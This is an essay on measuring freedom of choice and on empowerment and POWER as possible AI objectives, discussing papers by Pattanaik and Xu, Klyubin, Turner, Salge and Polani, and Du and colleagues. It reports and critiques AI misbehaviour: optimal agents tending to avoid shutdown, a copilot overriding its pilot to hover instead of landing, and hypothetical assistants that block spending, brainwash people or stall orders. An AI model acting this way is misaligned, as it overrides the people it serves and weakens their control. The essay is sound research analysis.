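| Three bus routes against bicycle and walk | 3 to 2 |
| Bicycle and walk against taxi | 2 to 1 |
| Taxi against three bus routes | 1 to 0 |

Each menu ranks above the next, and the last ranks above the first. Pattanaik and Xu's second rule from 1998 ranks them the same way. An AI that followed either rule could replace the buses with the taxi, replace the taxi with the bicycle and the walk, and then go back to the buses, counting each change as an improvement.

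Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ranking of the options, possibly with ties, determines which ones are essential. The ranking need not match anyone's actual preferences. If all options are tied, every option is essential and the rule reduces to counting options.

### Measuring how different the options are

Other proposals address the second bus directly. Pattanaik and Xu suggested in 2000 that we sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. The red and blue buses would count as one. But this method treats any two options as either similar or not, and Van Hees objects that this ignores degrees of difference. A blue train has more in common with a red bus than with red wine, but either pair could count as two groups under this rule.

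Measuring distances between options seems more precise. Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in space and ignores any new option that lies within the range of the existing ones. Van Hees points out that the result is odd if the options are opinions on a scale from left to right. A law allowing only the two most extreme opinions would give people as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this consequence.

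Van Hees tried to keep the independence axiom but make it sensitive to distance, where the distance from an item to a menu is the distance to the nearest item on that menu. In his version, if two menus rank equally and we add the same item to both, the menu that was further from the new item then ranks higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it still does after the addition, provided it was at least as far from the new item as the other menu was.

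This leads to a contradiction with only four options, such as holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. The menus {1} and {4} are equal by the no-choice axiom. If we add the three-week holiday to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because 3 is further from 1 than from 4. Adding the two-week holiday keeps the order, since it is one week away from both menus, so {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week one second, the same reasoning ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees finds a similar contradiction when the distance to a menu is measured to the furthest option on it.

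Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoided this problem in their 2002 theory of diversity by counting features instead of distances. Each feature $f$ has a weight $\lambda_f$, and a menu scores the weight of every feature that at least one of its options has:

$$v(A) = \sum_{f \text{ present in } A} \lambda_f$$

Suppose being a bus and being a train each have a weight of 10, while being red and being blue each have a weight of 0.1. A menu with only a blue bus scores 10.1. Adding a red bus raises the total to 10.2, while adding a grey train instead raises it to 20.1, if grey has no weight. Because every menu has a numerical score, the ranking can't be circular. This is probably the most useful repair for an AI's objective, but the designers have to decide which features matter and by how much. If they gave each colour a weight of 10, the AI could again raise its score substantially by painting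 buses different colours.

### Capabilities and exchanges

Sen's own approach changes what goes on the menu by focusing on people's capability to achieve the kind of lives they have reason to value, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes it. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) gives the example of two people with identical bicycles, one of whom has a disability that prevents her from riding. They own the same goods but do not have the same freedom to move about. Asking how satisfied they are would not reliably reveal the difference, because she may have come to terms with her situation. Income can also mislead. In 1984, South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka's figures were $360 and 70 years. An AI that followed Sen would therefore look at what people can do and be, and would have to weigh mobility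 against health, education and friendship, a choice of weights that Sen considered "inescapably evaluational".

Robert Sugden later took a different approach. His opportunity criterion is met when people can make any exchange they might want to make with one another, and it does not assume that their wants are consistent or stay the same. More opportunity is better for a person even if nobody can say which option she ought to choose. This suits the hope that an AI could serve people without knowing what they value. The approach also avoids counting, since a menu clearly offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything on the other menu and something else besides. But many menus can't be compared this way. If a robot clears the stove but uses the last of the milk, the student can now fry an egg but can't have milk in her tea, so neither her old menu nor her new one contains the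 other. Foster describes the "severe incompleteness" of ranking menus only by what they contain, and the "profound arbitrariness" of ranking them by number.

### What counts as one option

Somebody has to divide the world into options before any of these rules can be applied. A shopper can buy rice and milk in any amounts she can afford, so her menu has infinitely many items. One solution is to treat each combination as a point in space and measure the area or volume that the affordable points fill. With £10, rice at £1 a kilogram and milk at £2 a litre, she can afford a triangle of combinations with an area of 25. If the price of milk halves, the area doubles to 50.

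The area would also double if rice halved in price. With more goods, halving the price of caviar increases the volume by the same factor as halving the price of bread, even for someone who never buys caviar. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a volume measure for capabilities, that treating every dimension alike may be too restrictive when people consider some more important than others.

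Suppose an AI is considering whether to cut an apple into eighths for someone. If her options are the objects she could pick up, cutting the apple increases them from one to eight. If she has a knife and her options are to have the apple whole or in pieces, cutting it reduces them from two to one. An AI maximising her options would cut the apple under the first description and leave it whole under the second. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between the descriptions, because Pattanaik and Xu's axioms apply only once somebody has written the list $X$.

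## Measuring options by influence over what happens next

How many options someone has depends on how we describe them. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) suggested describing options by their results. They defined an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions can carry into what it later perceives. Two actions then count as different options only if the agent could perceive the difference. They give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The reader has one option if we consider only which page is open afterwards, but two if we include what she sees and feels while turning it.

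Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose goal for animals and robots that would cover a bacterium seeking sugar, a chimpanzee seeking status and a person seeking money. Their agents increase their own options, and other researchers later applied the measure to another agent's options.

### Counting the places an agent can reach

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, starts with an agent on an endless grid of squares. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring squares or stays put, and its sensor detects its position. After $n$ steps it could be on any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ squares, which is 61 squares after five steps. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five actions, but many end on the same square, so counting sequences would overstate the agent's options by a factor of about fifty. Its five-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of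 squares it could reach, $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. One bit is a choice between two outcomes, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes.

Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. If the agent can't move the box, it gets in the way, and the score nearby falls to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 squares. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome, and the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 outcomes. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

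In their other experiment, Klyubin and colleagues calculated an empowerment score for every square in a 100-square maze. Cannell cites this as evidence that agents maximising their own empowerment move to the centres of mazes, but the experiment did not include a moving agent. Five-step scores ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst square, with 11 squares in reach, to 5.52 bits in the best, with 46. Squares with high ten-step scores usually had a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that always stepped to the neighbouring square with the highest score would therefore tend to leave dead ends for better-connected parts of the maze, then stop there because it would have no reason to visit the places it could reach.

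In other tasks, the same score is also high for positions that people would choose. Anthony and colleagues report that in a pole-balancing task, the upright position is among the most empowered, even though the agent has not been told to keep the pole up.

### From a count to a channel

A count of reachable states works only when actions have certain results. The general definition treats an agent's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end of a noisy line. Let $A$ be the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and $S'$ the later state. $P(s' \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a$. Empowerment is then

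$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S') = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,P(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid a)}{P(s')}$$

where $P(s')$ is the overall probability of $s'$. The quantity $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information, meaning how much somebody who sees the later state learns, on average, about which action the agent took. Its maximum over all ways of choosing actions is the channel capacity, which engineers also use to measure how much a telephone line can carry. The 2005 definition uses the agent's later sensor reading in place of $S'$. In the maze this makes no difference, because the sensor reports the agent's position.

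Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show how the formula reduces to a count. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

If every action has one certain result, the last term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent makes all $k$ reachable states equally likely, which gives $\log_2 k$.

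### What an extra option is worth

Suppose someone can bring about any one of $k$ distinct outcomes with certainty. A plain count gives her a score of $k$, and empowerment gives her $\log_2 k$. Another possible measure is the expected value of her best outcome. If we know nothing about her tastes, we might assume that each outcome has an independent value for her, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ such values averages $k/(k+1)$, as it did for the random scores in chess.

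| Outcomes | Count | Empowerment (bits) | Expected best value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.91 | 0.97 |

All three measures rank these menus in the same order, but they would lead an AI to distribute options very differently. If the AI can give one more option either to someone who has 2 or to someone who has 29, the total count rises by 1 in both cases, so an AI maximising it would have no reason to prefer either person. Total empowerment rises about twelve times as much if the option goes to the person with 2, and the total expected best value rises nearly eighty times as much.

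The expected best value can also avoid counting the second bus as an extra opportunity. If a passenger always values the red bus and the blue bus equally, the better of the two is worth 0.5 on average, as much as one bus alone. Her empowerment still rises by one bit if she can see the colour. But for the expected best value to ignore the second bus, the designers have to know that colour doesn't matter to passengers.

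The measures disagree about unreliable actions too. Suppose someone has two buttons, and each produces the other's result 10% of the time. Both outcomes are still reachable, so the count stays at 2. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53$$

If she presses the button for the outcome she prefers, her expected value is $0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.63$. Reliable buttons would give her 0.67, and having no control would give her 0.5. The 10% error rate therefore removes nearly half of her empowerment but only a fifth of what she gains by being able to choose. An AI maximising empowerment would value reliability highly.

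If the error rate rises to 50%, the buttons do nothing and her empowerment is zero. At a 90% error rate, her empowerment is back to 0.53 bits, because someone who knows the buttons are usually swapped can press the other one. Someone who didn't know this would be worse off than with no buttons.

### Averaging over possible goals

The expected best value is a simple case of POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do if it might have any of a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent a goal by a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting in state $s$ can expect, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. POWER is then

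$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can move in one step to any of $k$ states and stay there has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$.

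Turner and colleagues use this measure to make instrumental convergence precise. Suppose an agent must choose between two one-way doors. The red door leads to one room, and the green door leads to a hallway with three rooms. The agent stays forever in whichever room it picks and cares only about the long run. If we shuffle four different rewards among the four rooms, the highest one is behind the green door in three-quarters of the arrangements. The green door is therefore the right choice for most goals, and it also leads to more POWER.

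The theorems extend this reasoning to much larger environments. They apply when the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see the whole state and always acts optimally. They also require that swapping some states for others can turn the set of options after one action into part of the set after the other. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the situations in which it could end up. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other.

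An agent that is switched off usually stays in one state for good, while one that stays on can still reach many. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents of this patient kind tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding immediate death is better under most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's scoring.

However, more POWER doesn't always mean a better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. With independent random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because gaining POWER can be a detour.

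### What the theorem lends to the proposal

An extra option never harms someone who always chooses well, whatever her goal, and we don't need a theorem to show that. The theorem matters when gaining some options means losing others, as in the example of the doors, and there it gives the proposal only moderate support. If people's goals were spread evenly over all the arrangements, an AI that sent everyone through the green door would deprive a quarter of them of their best room, which it could avoid by asking them first.

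Human goals are also unevenly spread. If the single room behind the red door is home, most people may want to go there, even though most arrangements of the rewards favour the hallway. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly describes the results as tendencies across possible goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". The results may therefore not hold for the particular person an AI serves.

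People's choices are also far from optimal. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory in 2022 to many other kinds of decision-maker, provided that the same decision procedure can be given different goals. This supports the claim that options are useful to agents who don't plan perfectly, but it doesn't settle which goals people have.

The theory is about agents seeking options for themselves, and researchers disagree about how much it implies about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the 2019 theorem doesn't establish that an AI would pursue its goals in catastrophic ways. Turner and colleagues agree that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

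### An alternative to Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots follow three laws. They must not injure people or let them come to harm, they must obey people, and they must protect themselves, and each law gives way to the ones before it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that robots can't apply such rules without understanding words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They propose replacing each law with a channel capacity:

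| Purpose of the law | Replacement | Whose actions | Whose senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting people | Human empowerment | The human's | The human's |
| Obedience | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's |
| Self-protection | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but doesn't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. If the robot stands right next to her, it restricts her movement and her empowerment falls. If it is far away from her, nothing it does affects her empowerment, so it has no reason to prefer one position to another. It also has no reason to block the laser until she is close enough to get past.

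Salge and Polani also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that chooses its moves by a weighted sum of such scores. It avoids blocking the player's way and kills enemies that are about to shoot her. In one scene, enemies threaten both of them, and the companion saves itself first and then the player, who has more health left. That was sensible in the circumstances, but it shows that a weighted sum, unlike Asimov's laws, doesn't guarantee that the human comes first.

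Transfer empowerment is meant to keep a robot responsive. Without it, the companion didn't follow the player down narrow corridors, where it had fewer moves. In another simulation, the robot copies a person's movements whenever it can see her, so she can steer it by walking. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to use such responses as a simple language of commands. But the score depends only on the robot responding consistently, so a robot that always went left when she pointed right would score as highly as one that went right.

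The proposal affects who ends up in control. When the person can decide where the robot goes, the robot can't, so her influence over it takes away some of its own empowerment. Seeking empowerment also gives the robot a reason to avoid people, because their unpredictability makes its actions less reliable. One game companion stayed out of the player's line of fire because it treated all her possible actions as equally likely, including shooting it. Its designers reduced this avoidance by having it assume that she wouldn't kill it. Whether a robot built this way would defer to people depends on the weights and on what it expects them to do.

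Salge and Polani do not present their scheme as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and it misses some obvious harms. A slap leaves someone able to go everywhere she could before, so a robot that measured her empowerment by the positions she could reach would not count the slap as a harm. The robot also needs a model of what she can do and perceive. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Steven Byrnes wrote that he had no idea how someone would spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle. The turtle's empowerment could be calculated with the formula, but only after someone had described its actions and senses.

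### Echoes, mirrors and notebooks

An agent that maximises its influence over its own observations can score well without achieving anything. Cannell's example is a text world with an echo command, which prints whatever the agent types. If the agent can type 100 characters and choose each from 32 symbols, the command gives it 500 bits of empowerment. The best square in the maze scored 6.41 bits over ten steps. A mirror has a similar effect because it shows an agent every movement the agent makes.

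Klyubin and colleagues described an early case of this without treating it as a fault. They imagined a creature evolving in complete darkness. Maximising its empowerment would normally get rid of its eyes, but if the creature could produce and see a flash of light, it would keep both its eyes and its ability to flash, whether or not flashing was useful.

Cannell proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead, as many later researchers do. The mirror then adds nothing to the agent's score, because it only shows the agent its movements, but a notebook still counts for too much. A page with room for 100 characters gives its owner 500 bits of influence, while an oven that she can turn on or off gives her one. This is the same problem as with the fifty teaspoons. POWER has a related problem. If every possible page has its own independent value, the notebook brings her score so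 close to the maximum that the oven adds almost nothing.

### Options that nobody could find

Channel capacity also counts options that you have in theory but not in practice. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You could never work out the sequence, but a simple calculation of your empowerment treats this money as just as accessible as your own savings. POWER has the same fault. Turner and colleagues point out that one of your possible plans is to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

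They suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan that the agent knows. In their example, an agent could reach five final states, but two of them each require finding one particular action out of an astronomical number. If the states have independent values between 0 and 1, the agent averages 0.5 when it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. Its score therefore rises as it learns, even though the world hasn't changed.

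This is a better measure for people, and it gives an assistant a reason both to explain things to them and to change them. Byrnes imagines an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to someone on Tuesday, and another that spends Monday brainwashing her to want more power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday on. He couldn't see how the formula would favour the first AI. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient, but the formula still doesn't penalise it.

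Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that empowerment ignores the limits of human reasoning, and add that it lacks a clear interpretation in terms of goals. They start instead from goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that a person reaches a given goal if she tries.

### How far ahead to look

The horizon can change the results completely. Salge and colleagues note that if we look only one step ahead, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. If we look far enough ahead in the maze, the agent can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square scores 6.64 bits and the measure gives the agent no reason to move. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-powerful agents have no basis for preferring one option to another.

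Extending the horizon doesn't always give a stable answer. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, however many there are. The usual measure also depends only on the state at the last step. Suppose two people can choose where to sleep tonight, but only one can choose her dinner. If the dinner leaves no trace by midnight, their empowerment at midnight is the same. POWER includes the value of what happens along the way, and it gives later steps less weight instead of using a cut-off. Somebody still has to choose the discount factor.

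A robot's time horizon determines which kinds of help it can recognise. Salge and Polani say that a robot maximising human empowerment might stop a bullet, but would need a much longer horizon to recognise the value of environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent damage later. An AI with that longer horizon would also have reasons to restrict people.

Looking further ahead also takes more computation. An agent with five actions has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. On the open grid these lead to only 841 squares, and a program can count the squares without listing every sequence. When results are uncertain, there is often no such shortcut. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with some probability for each sequence and repeatedly increases the probability of those with more distinctive results. It requires the likely results of every included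 sequence as input. It also usually assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it underestimates the influence of people, who can react to what happens on the way.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation required. Anthony and colleagues keep only the sequences that contribute most to the score, and extend those further. Others try a random sample of sequences or train neural networks to estimate the result. These methods make longer horizons practical, but an AI that maximises an estimate will tend to choose situations where the estimate is too high.

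## A landing assistant that preferred to hover

Salge and Polani tested their scores on simulated people. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler version on real people in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), and believed they were the first to do so successfully. They describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to wherever it thinks she is going, or it could clear the hallway and let her walk. Clearing the hallway leaves her in charge and doesn't require the robot to know her destination.

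### Guessing the goal or clearing the way

Du and colleagues first compared the two kinds of help on a small grid. Heavy blocks surround a simulated person, and a helper can push them onto neighbouring squares. The helper sees the person and the blocks but not her goal. One version guesses the goal from her movements. The other maximises her empowerment, which it estimates by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves. With the person starting in the middle of the grid, they found:

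| Helper | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The guessing helper sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The helper that maximised empowerment avoided this deadlock, but the person needed nearly twice as many steps with it as with a helper that knew the two candidate goals.

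### The copilot's reward

The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player loses points for crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. An AI copilot sees the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. It overrides an input only if it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin. During training, the copilot's reward at each step was

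$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ is the reward from the game, including the reward for landing between the flags. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is an estimate of the pilot's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is its weight.

Calculating empowerment properly would have taken too long for a copilot that was learning while a person played. Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely their end points varied. This is a crude substitute, because the end points can vary through chance as well as through the pilot's choices. They acknowledge assuming that the effect of chance is small and the same everywhere.

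The estimate also measures where the craft could go, no matter who steers it. Du and colleagues note that the pilot's and the copilot's empowerment are linked, since they control the same craft. A copilot that took over completely could therefore keep the "human" empowerment score high while the pilot had no influence.

### Twice as many landings

Du and colleagues first trained copilots with four kinds of flawed simulated pilot. The percentages of successful landings were:

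| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers only sideways | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Each copilot kept learning as its human partner played. The players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the empowerment bonus. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.55. Their average rating for having enough control was also higher, at 4.7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for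 the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the second copilot slowed and steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

Both copilots also earned the game's reward, so this is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it doesn't show that a copilot needs an empowerment bonus to be useful. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the target 14% of the time alone, 68.2% with a standard copilot and 91.7% with IDA, a copilot designed to intervene selectively. They also felt that IDA preserved more of their autonomy than the standard copilot did. The two experiments differ too much to compare their landing rates directly.

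The copilot in Du and colleagues' experiment also had more information about people's goals than the argument for maximising options requires. It wasn't given the pilot's intended landing spot, but its reward specified landing as the aim, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a known task.

### When hovering pays

Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. Higher weights generally made the copilot focus more on keeping the craft stable. If the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

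A small calculation shows why. Let landing be worth 1 point, and let the pilot have 64 possible outcomes while she is in the air and only one after landing. Landing then cuts her empowerment from six bits to none. If each bit is worth $w$ points to the copilot, its choice is between

$$\text{landing: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{hovering: } 6w$$

The copilot blocks the landing if $w$ is greater than 1/6.

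This treats the decision as a single choice, but Du and colleagues' copilot received its bonus at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of landing by 0.01 and earns another $6w$. The copilot therefore prefers to wait if $w$ is greater than 1/600. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it keeps hovering until something else ends the game. (These thresholds can't be compared with Du and colleagues' best weight of 0.001, because their bonus was not in bits.)

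One might object that a copilot which blocks landing also takes an option away. It does, but only one of 64, which reduces the pilot's empowerment by

$$\log_2 64 - \log_2 63 \approx 0.02 \text{ bits}$$

Letting her land reduces the measure of her options by six bits. The calculation gives the outcome she wants no more importance than any of the other 63. It also makes the copilot more obstructive when she has more options to lose. If 1,024 outcomes were possible in the air, landing would reduce the measure by ten bits, and in the single-choice version the copilot would block landing at any weight above 1/10.

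### Having an option and using it

The same problem arises whenever people use up their options. Having enough money for a house increases a person's options, but buying the house uses up the money. Two job offers give her a choice, which she loses when she signs a contract. An AI that maximised her options would help her get the money and the job offers, but would then have a reason to stop her from buying the house or accepting a job.

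Charlie Steiner's objection about saving without ever spending is one example. Zhao, in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, gives others that have little to do with money. Tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip can't leave when they like, and environmental protesters sometimes let others tie them to a tree. Zhao argues that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences. The protester gives up the option to leave easily because that makes her harder to move, so an AI that untied her to restore her options would defeat the protest.

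Steven Byrnes (2022) takes the objection further in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He distinguishes power that people seek as a means from the things they want it for, such as friendship, beauty and fun. He argues that an AI that maximised people's power would prefer that they not even want to "cash in" that power for the things they value.

Byrnes explains why an AI meant to empower people could stop them using their power. The AI aims to make people powerful later, but someone who has power now can lose that future power by spending her savings or jumping off a cliff. An AI that always gave priority to the future would therefore never let her have power in the present, so she would never get to use it.

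In replies that Byrnes included in the post, Cannell suggested giving the AI a fixed date. If it aimed to maximise people's power in 2048, its objective wouldn't depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem he had described. But until 2048 the AI would still oppose any spending that left people with less power on that date, and afterwards it would have no reason to protect them. Cannell's fuller proposal spreads the objective over time and has the AI learn how much weight to give each period, so somebody then has to decide whether it has learned the right weights.

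### A longer horizon

Cannell had not seen the hovering result when he wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. When a commenter pointed it out, he replied that the game was too short for empowerment to match what people want. He argued that a real craft has limited fuel, and the pilot dies if the fuel runs out in the air but may live for years after a safe landing, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would land.

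Suppose hovering gives the pilot six bits of empowerment per step for 100 steps, after which the fuel runs out and she dies. Landing now gives her three bits per step from then on, because she can walk around but no longer fly. Hovering gives her 600 bits in total, which landing exceeds only after 200 steps. An AI that maximises her total empowerment will therefore hover if it plans over 150 steps and land if it plans over 300.

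The reply therefore works for landing, because a real landing leads to more options later, but not for an action that permanently removes options.

Cannell also argued that the copilot hovered only because its settings were wrong, since it helped people when the settings were right. Zhao disagreed, because the appeal of empowerment was supposed to be that an AI could safely maximise it. Zhao's argument is stronger. Du and colleagues could find a good weight by counting successful landings because they knew that landing was the aim. An AI that doesn't know what people want can't choose the weight this way.

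Lengthening the horizon also makes spending look worse. Take someone with $10,000 in savings who spends $100 on a meal. If her options are proportional to her money, and her savings stay 1% lower than they would have been, she loses about 0.0145 bits in every year that follows. The total depends on how quickly the AI discounts later years:

| Yearly discount factor | Total cost of the meal (bits) |
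|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 1.45 |

If the AI treats her enjoyment as worth half a bit, it will approve of the meal in the first two cases and object in the third, even though her options and the meal are the same in all three. Choosing a discount factor means judging how much of the present she should give up for the future, and people reasonably disagree about that. Heitzig and Potham therefore list their discount factors among the objective's "normative parameters", those that reflect value judgements.

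A fixed cut-off has the same difficulty, and Zhao points out that it also creates special cases around the cut-off date. With a ten-year cut-off, for instance, a loan repayable in year eleven would look like free money.

Cannell would have the AI learn a discount rate from people, which means inferring preferences from behaviour. The proposal was supposed to make that largely unnecessary. He also expects people to become more patient as they get better at predicting the future, and he expects that they will eventually live indefinitely. The prediction about patience may be right, but it doesn't justify treating an eighty-year-old today as though she had centuries to plan for.

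### Spending as conversion

Cannell's other defence is that most spending exchanges one kind of power for another. A night out with friends turns money into social influence. The tourists on the submarine trip give up money and some hours of freedom, but they come back with knowledge and a good story. He accepts exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

This is a useful correction to the simplest form of the objection, in which every purchase is a loss. People often give up some options to gain others, and an AI with a reasonably long horizon would recognise the value of paying for a degree. But an exchange can still leave fewer options in total. To judge the submarine trip, the AI would have to compare the influence a tourist gains from telling her story with what she could otherwise do with the money. If the money would let her do more, the AI will advise her to stay at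 home, or perhaps to read about the deep sea and talk about that instead, even if she simply wants to see it.

The protester is a harder case. Being tied to the tree might give her political influence, which would count as a conversion. Or it might only keep the tree standing for another week, which could be all she wants. If she has no further use for the tree, her own score gives the AI no reason to let her make the exchange.

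### A wish to die

The commenter JenniferRM raised the most extreme case in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. She imagined an AI that had given her 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and asked how it would react if she then decided she had had enough and wanted to die.

Cannell conceded that an AI which aimed only to empower her would never want her to give up, but suggested that by then she might be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. She answered that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the proposal had failed. The objection also applies to smaller losses, because an AI that maximises her empowerment will disfavour anything that gives her less than the maximum.

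Cannell saw preventing suicide as a point in favour of his proposal. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. Cannell argued that most people who want to die would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could. Zhao replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and, in Zhao's view, sometimes the right choice.

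Cannell's argument is strong for people like Bob, whose wish comes from a treatable illness. It doesn't cover someone with a painful terminal illness, or the considered decision in JenniferRM's example. An AI that measured only options would treat all these people alike, because death leaves each of them with none. It might reach the right answer about Bob, but it would do so without considering his illness.

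Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from their own design, although they haven't analysed this case formally. An AI whose objective included a person's future power would give her the means to harm herself only if it predicted that she would most probably not use them.

### Delaying instead of refusing

For other irreversible orders, Heitzig and Potham predict that their AI would delay but eventually obey. Delay gives the person time to correct a mistake and leaves the decision open for longer. But if the AI never obeyed, she couldn't get the result she ordered, so the AI couldn't count it among the goals she could reach.

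They work this out for someone who wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the AI does best to ask her for one confirmation. By their formula, this raises her goal-attainment capability to 0.96, from 0.89 if the AI obeys at once. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay and the risk of wrongly cancelling a correct order would outweigh the added protection against mistakes.

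This is much better behaviour than hovering, but the proof assumes that the AI gives no weight to the person's power at later times, so it gains nothing by preserving her options after she has decided. An AI that did care about her later power would again have a reason to stall. The example also has only two possible results, so refusing one would remove half of her options. For the pilot with 64 outcomes, refusing to land removes less than 2%.

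### Adding the person's goals

Several researchers have proposed combining the two kinds of help. Du and colleagues noticed that when their goal-guessing helper got stuck, it could have recovered by switching to empowerment, because increasing the person's options would have moved the block off her goal. *NOPA* (2023) develops a home assistant that shifts from help that suits many goals to plans for a specific one as it becomes more certain. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) changes the empowerment measure so that the assistant increases a person's influence over the states she seems to want to reach, rather than over all states.

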